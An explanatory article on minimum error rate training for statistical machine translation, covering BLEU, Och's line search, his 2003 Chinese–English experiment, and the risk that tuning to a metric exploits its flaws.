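# Minimum error rate training: tuning statistical machine translation to BLEU

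## How statistical translation systems were built and scored before 2003

Minimum error rate training (MERT) is a method for setting the weights in a statistical machine translation system so that its output scores as high as possible on an automatic measure of translation quality. Franz Josef Och introduced the method in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), and it became the standard way to tune such systems. The measure was usually BLEU, which scores a system's output between 0 and 1 by comparing it with human translations. Researchers also compared systems and reported progress using BLEU, the same score they had tuned their systems to raise. The history of MERT is therefore a useful test of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

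Statistical machine translation began at IBM in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *A Survey of Statistical Machine Translation* (Lopez, 2007) describes it as a machine learning problem in which an algorithm learns to translate from many samples of human translation. Given a new sentence, the system generates many candidate translations, scores each one and outputs the one with the best score. Phrase-based systems, which translate short word sequences and reorder them, were the dominant kind from about 2003 to 2015.

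### Component models and their weights

Building a phrase-based system starts with a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) used the proceedings of the European Parliament, which held over 20 million words in each of eleven languages. Software first links each word to its likely counterparts in the paired sentence, then collects every pair of word sequences whose words link only to each other. In *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation*, Och and Ney (2004) extracted pairs such as "in unserer Abteilung" with "in our department" and "also wir" with "well we" from a single German sentence about a department's computer network. A phrase here is any run of consecutive words, whether or not it forms a grammatical unit. When Koehn and colleagues kept only phrases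 that were grammatical units, BLEU fell, partly because this excluded pairs such as "es gibt" (literally "it gives") with "there is".

Counting then gives each pair a probability. If an English phrase appears in 100 extracted pairs and a certain German phrase accompanies it in 60 of them, the probability of the German given the English is 0.6. The table of these probabilities is the translation model. A second component, the language model, needs only text in the target language. It estimates how likely each word is after the two or so words before it, so it gives higher scores to fluent output. Other components measure how far the system has moved phrases from their original order and how many words it has produced.

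Early systems combined the two main components by Bayes' rule. To translate a foreign sentence f, they looked for the English sentence e with the highest product of Pr(e), from the language model, and Pr(f | e), from the translation model. Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, objected that this product gives the best decision only if both probabilities are the true ones, and that trained models approximate the true ones poorly. They proposed a log-linear model instead:

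score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

Each h is a feature, a number that one component computes for the candidate, and each λ is the weight on that feature. The older rule is the special case with two features, the logarithms of the two probabilities, each with weight 1.

The weights affect which candidate the system outputs. Suppose candidate A has a log probability of −20 from the language model and −6 from the translation model, while candidate B has −16 and −9. With equal weights, A scores −26 and B scores −25, so the system outputs B. Doubling the weight on the translation model gives A −32 and B −34, so the system outputs A instead. The log-linear form also lets researchers add a feature without rebuilding the other components. One of the most useful is a count of the words in the output, since Och and Ney found that without it their system tended to produce sentences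 that were too short.

### Search, candidate lists and the development set

The decoder searches for the highest-scoring candidate. Exact search is NP-complete even for the simplest of IBM's word-based models, so decoders approximate. Koehn and colleagues' decoder starts with an empty translation and extends it from left to right. At each step it picks some untranslated foreign words, appends an English phrase for them and updates the score. It groups partial translations by the number of foreign words they cover, adds to each score an estimate for the remaining words, and keeps only the best in each group. In their experiments, keeping more than 100 per group changed the translation of only a few sentences.

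A decoder can also output its N highest-scoring candidates, called an N-best list. Researchers can try out new weights on this list instead of on the enormous set of possible translations. But new weights may favor a candidate that the old weights kept off the list, so weights that look good on the list can produce worse translations when the decoder uses them. To address this, Och and Ney translated with the current weights, added the new candidates to the old list, computed new weights and translated again until the list stopped growing. Five to seven rounds sufficed in practice and left 500 to 1,000 candidates per sentence.

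Setting the weights, called tuning, requires sentences that the component models were not trained on. Neubig and Watanabe (2016) explain in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that the translation model can memorize long phrases from its training text. These phrases reproduce that text's reference translations almost perfectly, so tuning on it would produce weights that rely heavily on them, even though new text seldom contains them. Researchers therefore usually train the component models on hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of sentence pairs, tune the weights on a separate development set of about a thousand, and publish the score on a third set reserved for testing.

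### BLEU

Tuning and testing both need a way to score output. Human judgment is the obvious choice, but as Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, observed, it is too slow and expensive to guide everyday research. In July 2001 IBM researchers presented an automatic substitute, the "bilingual evaluation understudy" or BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with one or more reference translations:

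BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. A word counts as matched only as often as it appears in a reference, so repeating "the" adds no matches beyond that number. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output length c is at least the reference length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

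For example, the candidate "the delegation of china will fully support the chair ." has ten words and the reference "the chinese delegation will fully support the chair ." has nine, counting the full stop as a word.

| Sequence length | Matches | Sequences in candidate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 (all but "of" and "china") | 10 | 0.800 |
| 2 words | 5 | 9 | 0.556 |
| 3 words | 4 | 8 | 0.500 |
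| 4 words | 3 | 7 | 0.429 |

The candidate is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. The product of the four precisions is 0.095, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of about 0.556. Papers often multiply this by 100 and report 55.6. The candidate is a good translation, but it loses points because "of china" and "chinese" are different strings, and every longer sequence that includes the mismatch also fails to match.

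BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision alone favors short output. Every n-gram in the fragment "will fully support the chair ." appears in the reference, so all four of its precisions are 1. It has six words and the reference has nine, so the penalty is exp(1 − 9/6), or 0.607. The fragment's BLEU is therefore also 0.607, which is higher than the complete sentence's even though the fragment has no subject.

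BLEU is meant to score a whole test set, however, not individual sentences. The standard calculation adds up the matches and the sequence counts over all the sentences before dividing. Suppose the example had a second sentence, with the candidate "he did not answer ." and the reference "he gave no answer ." Three of the candidate's five words match, as does one of its four pairs, but no longer sequence does. On its own it scores zero, because one precision of zero makes the whole product zero, and the average of the two sentence scores is 0.278. Pooling the counts instead gives precisions of 11/15, 6/13, 4/11 and 3/9, and a BLEU of 0.450. The brevity penalty also compares total lengths, so a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. Each sentence's effect on the score therefore depends on all the others, and BLEU cannot be maximized exactly by treating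 each sentence separately.

### Other measures and human judges

BLEU had several alternatives, most of which count errors, so lower scores are better. In *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, Mauser, Hasan and Ney define the common ones as follows.

- Word error rate (WER) is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. The example about the Chinese delegation needs three edits for nine words, or 33%.
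- Position-independent error rate (PER) compares the words and ignores their order. The same example needs two edits, or 22%.
- Translation edit rate (TER), which dates from 2006, resembles WER but counts the move of a whole block of words as one edit. Moving a five-word clause can cost ten edits under WER.
- The NIST score, for which higher is better, is a variant of BLEU from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It gives rare word sequences more weight than common ones, and NIST's *Automatic Evaluation of Language Translation using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics* (2001) describes its length penalty as "gentler" than BLEU's.

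Human judges may score each sentence for fluency (how natural it reads) and adequacy (how much of the original content it conveys), typically on five-point scales. They may instead rank several systems' outputs for the same source sentence, or choose the better of two outputs. Rankings and preferences show which system is better, but not whether any of them is good. In their 2002 paper, Och and Ney used their own group's scale, on which an examiner gave each sentence an error score from 0.0 to 1.0.

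### How researchers set the weights

That paper also introduced the first systematic way to train the weights of the log-linear model. The probability of a candidate is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates. Training searches for the weights that make the reference translations most probable, by maximizing the sum of log p(e | f) over the development set. Speech recognition researchers called this kind of objective maximum mutual information (MMI), and later translation papers use that name.

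Two approximations made training workable. Och and Ney summed over an N-best list because there is no efficient way to sum over all possible translations. The human reference was often missing from the list because the system could not have produced it, so they used the candidate with the fewest word errors as the reference instead. The resulting objective had a single optimum, which their algorithm was guaranteed to approach.

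They tested the method on Verbmobil, a German–English task about making appointments and booking travel, with 58,073 sentence pairs for training, 276 for development and 251 for testing. The baseline had four features, all with weight 1.

| System | BLEU (%) | WER (%) | Sentence error by human judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 35.9 |
| Trained weights | 49.7 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
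| + word count feature | 54.1 | 38.6 | 29.9 |
| + second language model | 55.0 | 38.3 | 29.1 |
| + conventional dictionary | 55.2 | 38.4 | 28.8 |

Training the weights alone added 5.8 points of BLEU. The main phrase feature ended up with about ten times the weight of the reordering feature. The test set was small and its domain narrow, but the human examiner's scores improved at every step, including weight training.

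Even so, the objective was not connected to the score researchers used to judge the result. Consider two sentences with two candidate translations each, where the better candidate has the lower probability. In the first, new weights raise the better candidate's probability from 1% to 10%. The system still outputs the other candidate, so BLEU does not change, yet the training objective rises by log 10, or 2.3. In the second, new weights raise the better candidate's probability from 45% to 55%. The system now outputs the better candidate, but the objective rises by only 0.2. Given a choice between the two changes, MMI training would favor the first. It also penalizes a nearly correct translation as much as nonsense of equal probability.

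Och and Ney suggested at the end of their 2002 paper that it might be promising to optimize the weights directly for the error rate, as speech recognition researchers had proposed. For that year's NIST evaluation of Chinese–English systems, they did something close to this, changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that raised the automatic score on held-out text. Their system scored 7.65 on the NIST measure, against 7.34 for the best competing research system and 6.08 for the best commercial one. The procedure started from the Verbmobil weights, and its result depended on that starting point. It could also stop short of the best setting, and it was practical only for a very small number of weights.

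## How minimum error rate training works

MMI training rewards weights that make good translations more probable. Minimum error rate training ignores the probabilities and judges a set of weights only by the translations the system outputs with them. For each development sentence, the system picks its highest-scoring candidate, and a metric counts the errors in that candidate. Training looks for the weights that give the smallest total:

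λ̂ = argmin over λ of Σₛ E(rₛ, ê(fₛ; λ))

ê(fₛ; λ) = the candidate e in Cₛ with the highest λ₁h₁(e, fₛ) + … + λₘhₘ(e, fₛ)

Here fₛ is the s-th source sentence, rₛ is its reference translation, Cₛ is its list of candidates, and E is the number of errors in the chosen candidate. To tune to BLEU, researchers minimize 1 − BLEU over the whole development set. Only the winning candidates affect this value, so the objective matches the reported score, unlike the MMI objective.

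### Why gradients and grids work badly

Most methods for training statistical models calculate the gradient, which shows how the objective changes as each weight changes slightly, and then move the weights to improve it. This fails here because a slight change in a weight usually leaves the system's output, and therefore its BLEU score, unchanged. Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) illustrate this in *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* with a system that has two features, a translation model and a language model, and four candidates for one sentence. If the translation model's weight is 1, the system outputs "This is a small house", which matches the reference, for any language model weight between about −0.33 and 1.38. It outputs "This is it" above that range and "This is small house" below it. On a version of BLEU that uses only one- and two-word sequences, these three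 outputs score 100, 29.6 and 63.6 respectively.

Raising the language model's weight from 0.5 to 1.3 changes every candidate's score but not the output, so BLEU stays at 100. At 1.38, BLEU drops to 29.6 in one jump. The objective is a step function, so its gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, and doesn't show which way to change the weights. Adding more sentences makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the gradient on each step is still zero. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the output depends only on the ratio between the weights.

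Another approach, called grid search, is to try many evenly spaced values and keep the best. This is slow because each trial means rescoring every sentence's candidates to find the new winners, as Zaidan (2009) points out in *Z-MERT*. With 1,000 sentences and 300 candidates for each, each setting of the weights requires 300,000 scores, and trying ten values for each of eight weights would mean 100 million settings. Varying one weight at a time takes much less computation, but Venugopal, Zollmann and Waibel (2005), in *Training and Evaluating Error Minimization Rules for Statistical Machine Translation*, expected the spacing of the grid to be difficult to choose. Wide spacing can skip the best values, while with narrow spacing most of the time is spent on values that give identical output.

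### The exact line search

Och's contribution was an efficient way to calculate exactly where the output changes. The search starts from the current weights λ and a direction d, a list of numbers that sets how much each weight changes per unit of step size g. The weights after a step are λ + g·d. In the simplest case, d changes one weight and leaves the others alone. The score of a candidate is then

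score(e; g) = (λ₁h₁ + … + λₘhₘ) + g × (d₁h₁ + … + dₘhₘ) = a + g × b

The intercept a is the candidate's score under the current weights. The slope b is how fast that score changes as g grows. If only one weight changes, b is the value of that weight's feature. Neither a nor b depends on g, so each candidate's score is a straight line in g.

For example, with both weights at 1, two candidates from the previous section scored −26 and −25, and their translation model log probabilities were −6 and −9. Raising the translation model's weight by g changes the scores to −26 − 6g and −25 − 9g. These lines cross at g = 1/3, where the weight is 4/3. The system outputs the second candidate below that weight and the first above it, so there is no need to test any other value.

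With more candidates, the system outputs the one whose line is highest at a given g. The connected top segments of these lines form the upper envelope. A straight line can be on top for at most one continuous range of g, so a list of K candidates produces at most K ranges. Some lines are never on top, and Dyer (2013), in *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, calls these "obscured". The search can ignore the errors of their candidates because no step in that direction would make the system output them.

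Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, find the envelope as follows:

1. Sort the lines by slope, from lowest to highest. The line with the lowest slope is on top when g is a very large negative number.
2. Take the next line and calculate where it crosses the last line on the envelope.
3. If that crossing comes before the point where the last line itself reached the top, the last line is never on top. Remove it and compare the new line with the one before.
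4. Otherwise, add the new line to the envelope and go on to the next.

If two lines have the same slope, the procedure keeps the one with the higher intercept. After sorting, it handles each line at most three times, so sorting takes most of the time and the total grows in proportion to K log K. Cer and colleagues describe a simpler version that starts with the line that is currently highest, finds its nearest crossing with any other line, moves there and repeats. It may need to compare every candidate with every other, so its time can grow with K².

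### A worked example

Suppose the development set has two sentences, with the following candidates:

| Sentence | Candidate | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 − g | 3 |
| 1 | B | 3 + g | 1 |
| 1 | C | 2g | 2 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | E | 1 + g | 4 |

For sentence 1, the order by slope is A, B, C. A starts on top. B crosses A at g = 0.5, where 3 + g = 4 − g. C crosses B at g = 3, where 2g = 3 + g. This is after B reached the top, so B stays on the envelope. The output is therefore A below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 3, and C above 3. A fourth candidate with a constant score of 2.5 would come between A and B in the order and cross A at 1.5. But B would cross the fourth candidate at −0.5, before that candidate reached the top, so the procedure would remove it.

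For sentence 2, D and E cross at g = 1. Merging the crossing points of both sentences gives 0.5, 1 and 3, which divide the line into four intervals.

| Step size g | Output for sentence 1 | Output for sentence 2 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A | D | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | B | D | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1 to 3 | B | E | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Above 3 | C | E | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Any g between 0.5 and 1 gives three errors, the minimum. A grid search over 0, 2 and 4 would have missed this minimum, because the totals there are 5, 5 and 6.

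The sweep goes from left to right and updates the error total at each crossing instead of recounting the errors in each interval. At g = 0.5 only sentence 1 changes, from three errors to one, so the total falls by two. At g = 1 only sentence 2 changes, and the total rises by two. Even with a thousand sentences, each crossing usually changes the output of one sentence, so the program only has to add the difference in errors between that sentence's new output and its old one.

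All values inside the best interval score equally well on the development set, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. The midpoint, here 0.75, is a common choice, and *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) gives robustness as the reason. A value close to a crossing point is riskier because a small difference in the scores would switch the output to a worse candidate. Macherey and colleagues also merge neighboring intervals with the same error count, which gives a wider range to choose from.

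### From error counts to BLEU

The example adds up errors sentence by sentence. BLEU scores cannot be added this way, so the program adds up the counts used to compute them. For each candidate, it stores the length of the reference and, for sequences of one to four words, the number that match and the total number of each length. At each crossing point, it subtracts the old winner's counts from the totals, adds the new winner's counts, and computes BLEU from the new totals.

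To apply this to the example, suppose the references have ten words for sentence 1 and eight for sentence 2, and the candidates have these counts:

| Candidate | Matches (1, 2, 3, 4 words) | Sequences (1, 2, 3, 4 words) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 10, 9, 8, 7 |
| B | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 10, 9, 8, 7 |
| C | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 10, 9, 8, 7 |
| D | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 7, 6, 5, 4 |
| E | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |

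The crossing points do not move, because they depend only on the model's scores. The sweep now gives a BLEU score for each interval:

| Step size g | Outputs | Total matches | Total sequences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A, D | 13, 9, 6, 3 | 17, 15, 13, 11 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 to 1 | B, D | 15, 11, 8, 5 | 17, 15, 13, 11 | 0.615 |
| 1 to 3 | B, E | 13, 10, 7, 4 | 18, 16, 14, 12 | 0.524 |
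| Above 3 | C, E | 12, 9, 6, 3 | 18, 16, 14, 12 | 0.448 |

The interval from 0.5 to 1 is still the best, even though its output has 17 words against 18 in the references and so incurs a brevity penalty of 0.943. But two intervals that tied at five errors now have different scores. B and E together score higher than A and D because they contain more matching sequences of two or more words and incur no brevity penalty. Since the choice of metric can change how intervals rank, it can also change which step is best.

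Dyer notes that nearly every translation metric in use, including TER and WER, can be calculated from counts that add up in this way. The program needs these counts only for candidates that have the highest model score at some point on the search line, so even slow metrics are practical. Dyer adds that asking people for judgments during the search is feasible.

Z-MERT, Zaidan's free tuning program, lets users add a metric by writing two functions. One produces the counts for a candidate, and the other turns the totals into a score. Zaidan demonstrates this with a metric that gives one point if the first word of the output matches the first word of a reference, and another if the last word matches the last. The program can tune a system to this metric in the same way as to BLEU, because the line search does not depend on what the counts measure.

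### Searching over all the weights

A line search finds the best step in one direction, but a phrase-based system has several weights, and often between ten and thirty. The complete method repeats the line search many times inside a loop that also runs the decoder:

1. Translate the development set with the current weights, and save the N highest-scoring candidates for each sentence with their feature values.
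2. Add these candidates to the lists from earlier rounds.
3. Run a line search on each weight in turn, and make the one change that improves the metric most. Repeat until no single change helps.
4. Repeat step 3 from a number of random starting weights, and keep the best result.
5. Return to step 1 with the new weights. Stop when the decoder produces no new candidates, or when no starting point gives an improvement.

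Some programs also stop when the weights barely change, or after a fixed number of rounds. Zaidan's sample configuration uses lists of 300 candidates and 20 starting points per round, including the best set of weights from the previous round. Venugopal and colleagues report that this kind of training took several minutes on a French–English system with seven free weights.

Step 3 changes one weight at a time, as does the tuning program in Moses, a widely used open-source translation toolkit. This search can stop at a setting that no change to a single weight would improve, even if changing two weights at once would. For example, language models give lower scores to longer sentences, so raising the language model's weight alone may make the output too short, while raising the word count's weight alone may make it too long. Raising both might improve the output, but a search that tests them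 separately would reject each change.

Och recommended Powell's method, which deals with this by adding diagonal directions. After a line search in every direction, it replaces one of the old directions with the direction of the total movement. Cer and colleagues point out that the method assumes the search stays in one region, where the objective is roughly a smooth bowl. But Och's line search covers the entire line and can jump to a distant region, where the directions built up so far may be of little use. Macherey and colleagues instead add a large number of random directions, each of which changes many weights together.

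The search in step 3 has a similar problem. It stops at the first setting that no available direction improves, which may be much worse than the best one. Random starting points are meant to address this. Moore and Quirk (2008), in *Random Restarts in Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, call the use of several starting points well established, although they knew of no systematic study of its benefits.

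### Why the decoder must run again

The loop of translating, merging lists and retraining comes from Och and Ney's earlier work. It guards against weights that work well on the N-best list but not in the decoder. Neubig and Watanabe give the example of a list on which every candidate is too short. The weight search may then strongly favor long output, and the decoder, which is not limited to the list, will produce translations that are far too long.

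Macherey and colleagues measured this effect on a Chinese–English system with 50 candidates per sentence. BLEU on the development set fell by more than 27 points after the first round of training and did not recover until the fifth. It recovered because the bad translations were merged into the candidate list with their low metric scores, so the search had to find weights that ranked them below better ones.

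Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009), in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses*, saw a similar collapse when they tuned a Spanish–English system on 2,000 sentences with 200 candidates each. The weights from the second round gave a BLEU score close to zero. Training settled after five or six rounds when their program kept the lists from all earlier rounds, and was slower and less stable when it kept fewer.

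### What the method guarantees

For a given starting point, direction and set of candidate lists, the line search finds the best value of the metric along that line. Many other line search methods find only a local optimum and may miss a better one farther away.

Galley and Quirk (2011), in *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, explain that even a perfect line search may never reach the best full set of weights without a way to choose the right directions. The errors attached to the segments of the upper envelope can rise and fall in any order, even though the envelope is convex.

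The guarantee also applies only to the candidates on the lists. Galley and Quirk describe this as an unavoidable approximation when translation and tuning are separate steps. Even a list that has stopped growing can lack good translations, because the decoder's search is approximate.

Finally, the objective does not account for how well the weights work on other sentences. Cer and colleagues describe a hypothetical setting with a BLEU score of 39.1 on the development set, surrounded by settings that score below 10. Standard MERT would choose it over a broad region that scored 39.0, even though a slight difference between the development sentences and new text could push the system into one of the bad regions.

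### The smoothed error count

Och also proposed an objective without jumps. Instead of counting only the errors of the winning candidate, the smoothed error count averages the errors of all candidates on the list, giving more weight to those with higher probability:

Σₛ Σₖ E(rₛ, eₛ,ₖ) × p(eₛ,ₖ | fₛ)^α / Σⱼ p(eₛ,ⱼ | fₛ)^α

Here eₛ,ₖ is the k-th candidate for sentence s, and α controls the amount of smoothing. If α is 0, every candidate counts equally and the weights have no effect. As α grows, the highest-scoring candidate's share approaches 1 and the result approaches the ordinary error count.

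In the worked example, sentence 1 has three errors at g = 0.4, because A is the output. The scores of A, B and C are 3.6, 3.4 and 0.8. With α = 1, their shares are 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03, and the smoothed count is 2.10. It is 2.46 at α = 5 and 2.96 at α = 20. If g rises to 0.45, the output is still A and the ordinary count stays at three, but the smoothed count with α = 1 falls to 2.05, because the better candidate B is closer to winning. Methods that use gradients can minimize the smoothed count because it responds to small changes like this one.

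Smoothing makes the surface continuous but does not remove its local minima, as Venugopal and colleagues note. It also makes the overall size of the weights matter, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling α. BLEU is hard to use here because the formula needs a separate error value for each candidate. A common substitute is BLEU+1, which adds one to the matches and totals for sequences of two or more words, so that a sentence with no matching four-word sequence does not automatically score zero. But Neubig and Watanabe report that the average of these sentence scores is not a very accurate approximation of BLEU over a whole set of sentences. The exact line search does not need a substitute. Och found that the smoothed and unsmoothed objectives performed about equally well.

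## The 2003 experiment and its inventor's warning

Och tested the method on the "small data" track for translating Chinese news into English in the 2002 evaluation of TIDES, a language technology program of the US defense research agency DARPA. He trained the component models on only 5,109 sentence pairs and a dictionary of about 82,000 entries. Och and Ney had used more than eleven times as many sentence pairs for Verbmobil.

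The phrase-based system had eight features, including a count of the phrases in the translation. It had no special rules for numbers, dates or names. Tuning again took five to seven rounds, each producing about 200 candidates per sentence. The development set had 640 sentences and the test set 878.

Och tuned this system in seven ways. The first used MMI, the 2002 objective that makes good translations more probable. Four others used two error rates, each in an ordinary and a smoothed version. Multi-reference word error rate (mWER) counts the edits needed to reach the closest of several reference translations, and mPER is its position-independent counterpart. The last two used BLEU and the NIST score. Och then scored all seven tuned systems on mWER, mPER, BLEU and NIST.

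| Tuning criterion | mWER (%) | mPER (%) | BLEU (%) | NIST | Words in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 68.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 5.76 | 21,933 |
| mWER | 68.3 | 50.2 | 13.5 | 6.28 | 22,914 |
| Smoothed mWER | 68.2 | 50.2 | 13.2 | 6.27 | 22,902 |
| mPER | 70.2 | 49.8 | 15.2 | 6.71 | 24,399 |
| Smoothed mPER | 70.0 | 49.7 | 15.2 | 6.69 | 24,198 |
| BLEU | 76.1 | 53.2 | 17.2 | 6.66 | 28,002 |
| NIST | 73.3 | 51.5 | 16.4 | 6.80 | 26,602 |
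| Largest 95% interval | ±2.7 | ±1.9 | ±0.8 | ±0.12 | |

In these test-set scores, lower is better for the two error rates, and higher is better for BLEU and NIST. Tuning to BLEU raised the BLEU score by about half compared with MMI, from 11.3 to 17.2, far more than the margin of error. It also produced the worst word error rate of the seven systems (76.1%, against 68.0% for MMI) and the worst position-independent error rate.

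### Each measure favors its own system

Och concluded that, in most cases, tuning to a measure gives the best test result on that measure. Later papers cite the experiment for this pattern, including *Beyond BLEU* (2019), which describes the usual result for statistical systems as "tuning to optimize a metric leads to the best performance on that metric".

BLEU and NIST fit the pattern, and so does mPER, apart from a 0.1-point difference in favor of its smoothed version. Word error rate is the exception. The MMI system scored 68.0% on it, slightly better than the 68.3% of the system Och had tuned to it, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Och's explanation was that MMI training had aimed at the candidates with the fewest word errors, which biased it toward word error rate. On the development set the mWER system did better, as expected, with 69.7% against 70.7% for MMI.

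Although NIST is a variant of BLEU, the BLEU-tuned system came only fourth on it, behind the NIST-tuned system and both systems tuned to mPER, a measure that ignores word order. The BLEU-tuned system and the two mPER-tuned systems scored too close together to rank reliably, but tuning to BLEU still gave no clear advantage on NIST over tuning to the much cruder mPER.

### The effect of length

According to Och, much of the variation between the systems came from the length of their output. The reference translations of the test set averaged 26,489 words. The MMI system produced 17% fewer words than that, and the BLEU-tuned system 6% more.

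Word error rate tends to favor short output because it counts a correct word in the wrong place as two errors. Suppose the reference is "he will fully support the chair ." and the system outputs "he will support the chair fully ." Correcting the output takes two edits, deleting "fully" at the end and inserting it after "will". If the system leaves the word out, the only edit needed is the insertion. When a system is likely to misplace a word, omitting it can therefore lower the error rate.

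BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the references. Based on the average reference length, the penalty for the MMI system is exp(1 − 26,489/21,933), or 0.81. Without it, the system's score would have been about 13.9 instead of 11.3. By this rough calculation, 2.6 of the 5.9 points gained by tuning to BLEU came from avoiding the penalty, and the other 3.3 came from a higher share of matching word sequences. The exact split depends on which reference length the scoring program used for each sentence.

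The BLEU-tuned output was too long on the test set for a different reason. On the development set, the system produced 13,325 words, close to the references' average of 13,573. But the development references have 1.16 English words per Chinese word, while the test references have only 1.09. The system produced about 1.13 on the development set and 1.15 on the test set, so weights that gave roughly the right length in development made the test output too long.

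This explains only part of the poor word error rate. On the development set, the BLEU-tuned system had a word error rate of 76.8%, against 70.7% for MMI, even though its output was about the right length. The two systems therefore ranked differently on BLEU and word error rate even on the sentences Och used for tuning.

### Why Och expected better translations

A higher BLEU score or a lower word error rate is not valuable in itself. Och expected that the "true" quality of the translations had also improved, because earlier work had found that some automatic measures correlate with human judgments of fluency and adequacy. But no human judged the output of the seven systems, so the experiment offered less evidence of translation quality than Och and Ney's 2002 paper, which had included human scores.

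Doddington had reported one of the correlations that Och relied on. He used translations from French, Spanish and Japanese in a 1994 evaluation and from Chinese in a 2001 evaluation, which human assessors had scored for adequacy and fluency. For machine translation systems, the correlation between BLEU and the human scores was above 90% in every comparison except the fluency of Japanese–English systems. Doddington suggested that those systems were too similar in quality for the correlation to show.

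This was good evidence that BLEU could tell a better system from a worse one, but it may not have carried over to Och's comparison. The Chinese–English result, the closest to Och's task, rested on six commercial systems. Nine research systems took part in the same evaluation, but human assessors did not score them. The correlation was also much lower for professional translators than for machines. Doddington suggested that this was possibly because the differences between translators were subtler and harder to detect by counting word sequences. Och's seven outputs all came from one system with different weights, so some of the differences between them may have been subtle too.

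Doddington's systems had also not been tuned to BLEU. The 1994 systems were seven years older than the metric, and the commercial Chinese systems were off-the-shelf products, so a high BLEU score was a by-product of translating well. In Och's experiment, a program searched for the weights with the highest BLEU score. The correlation might hold under such tuning, but Doddington's data could not show whether it would.

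Because the measures gave such different results on the Chinese task, Och expected some to correlate with human judgments better than others, and listed the choice of measure as an open question. Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008) were still asking whether improvements in one measure really lead to better translation. Other studies, notably *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010), compared systems that differed only in their tuning metric.

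Some later descriptions of the experiment leave out this uncertainty. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments*, for instance, credits Och with showing that tuning directly to the metric brings "considerable qualitative gains". Och showed a gain in automatic scores and argued that quality had probably improved too.

### The warning

Och begins his conclusion by suggesting that if somebody developed a measure that agreed with human judges better than BLEU does, researchers could tune to it in the same way. Better measures would then lead directly to better translation.

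For the same reason, the method depends heavily on the quality of the measure. Och warned that tuning directly to a measure might exploit its weaknesses and give "better scores without improved translation quality", and saw this as a new challenge for designers of automatic measures.

Designers had already considered gaming. Doddington wrote that the brevity penalty was there to help prevent it, and that giving common word sequences less weight would also make it harder. NIST's version of the penalty halves the score when the output has two-thirds as many words as the references, but hardly changes it for small differences. These safeguards deal with tricks that a person might think of, such as submitting only the safest fragments of each sentence. MERT can exploit a flaw in the measure without anyone thinking of a trick, because the program keeps the weights with the highest score, whether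 that score comes from better translations or from the flaw.

The Chinese delegation example shows what such a flaw could look like, since a fragment with no subject scored higher on BLEU than a good, complete translation. If some setting of the weights made a system drop subjects that it tended to word differently from the references, the translations would get worse, but BLEU would rise as long as the total output did not become too short.

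### Two ways for tuning to go wrong

Och also warned that the weights may overfit, working well on the sentences in the development set but less well on others. Both problems produce a high development-set score that overstates how good the system is, but they differ in what happens on new text.

| What tuning has done | Development score | Test score on the same metric | Human judgment of new text |
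|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the translations | Rises | Rises | Better |
| Overfitted the development set | Rises | Rises less, or falls | Little or no better |
| Exploited the metric | Rises | Rises | No better, or worse |

A separate test set is the standard protection against overfitting. In Och's experiment, tuning to BLEU instead of MMI raised the score by 7.4 points on the development set, from 12.2 to 19.6, and by 5.9 points on the test set, so most of the gain carried over to sentences not used in tuning. Fitting the development set made the test output too long, but this did not cancel the gain.

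The test set offers no such protection against exploiting the metric. A system that drops awkward subjects gains BLEU on new sentences for the same reason as on the development set, so its test score rises too. To detect the problem, researchers have to evaluate the output with something other than the tuning metric. Human judgment is the most direct check. Another automatic measure can give a hint, as the rise in word error rate did in Och's experiment, but that rise is hard to interpret because word error rate has its own weaknesses, including a tendency to reward omitted words.

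Tuning on more sentences reduces overfitting because chance features of a few sentences then have less influence on the total. It doesn't fix a flaw in the metric, which remains however many sentences are used. A better search algorithm may even make this problem worse, since it is more likely to find a setting that scores well because of the flaw.

### How many weights are safe

Och did not establish how many weights MERT could reliably set with a development set of a given size, but expected that tuning many more than eight would cause serious overfitting. He suggested that the smoothed error count had brought no clear gain in this experiment because eight weights were too few to overfit badly. Smoothing might allow researchers to tune more weights, but Och left that question open too.

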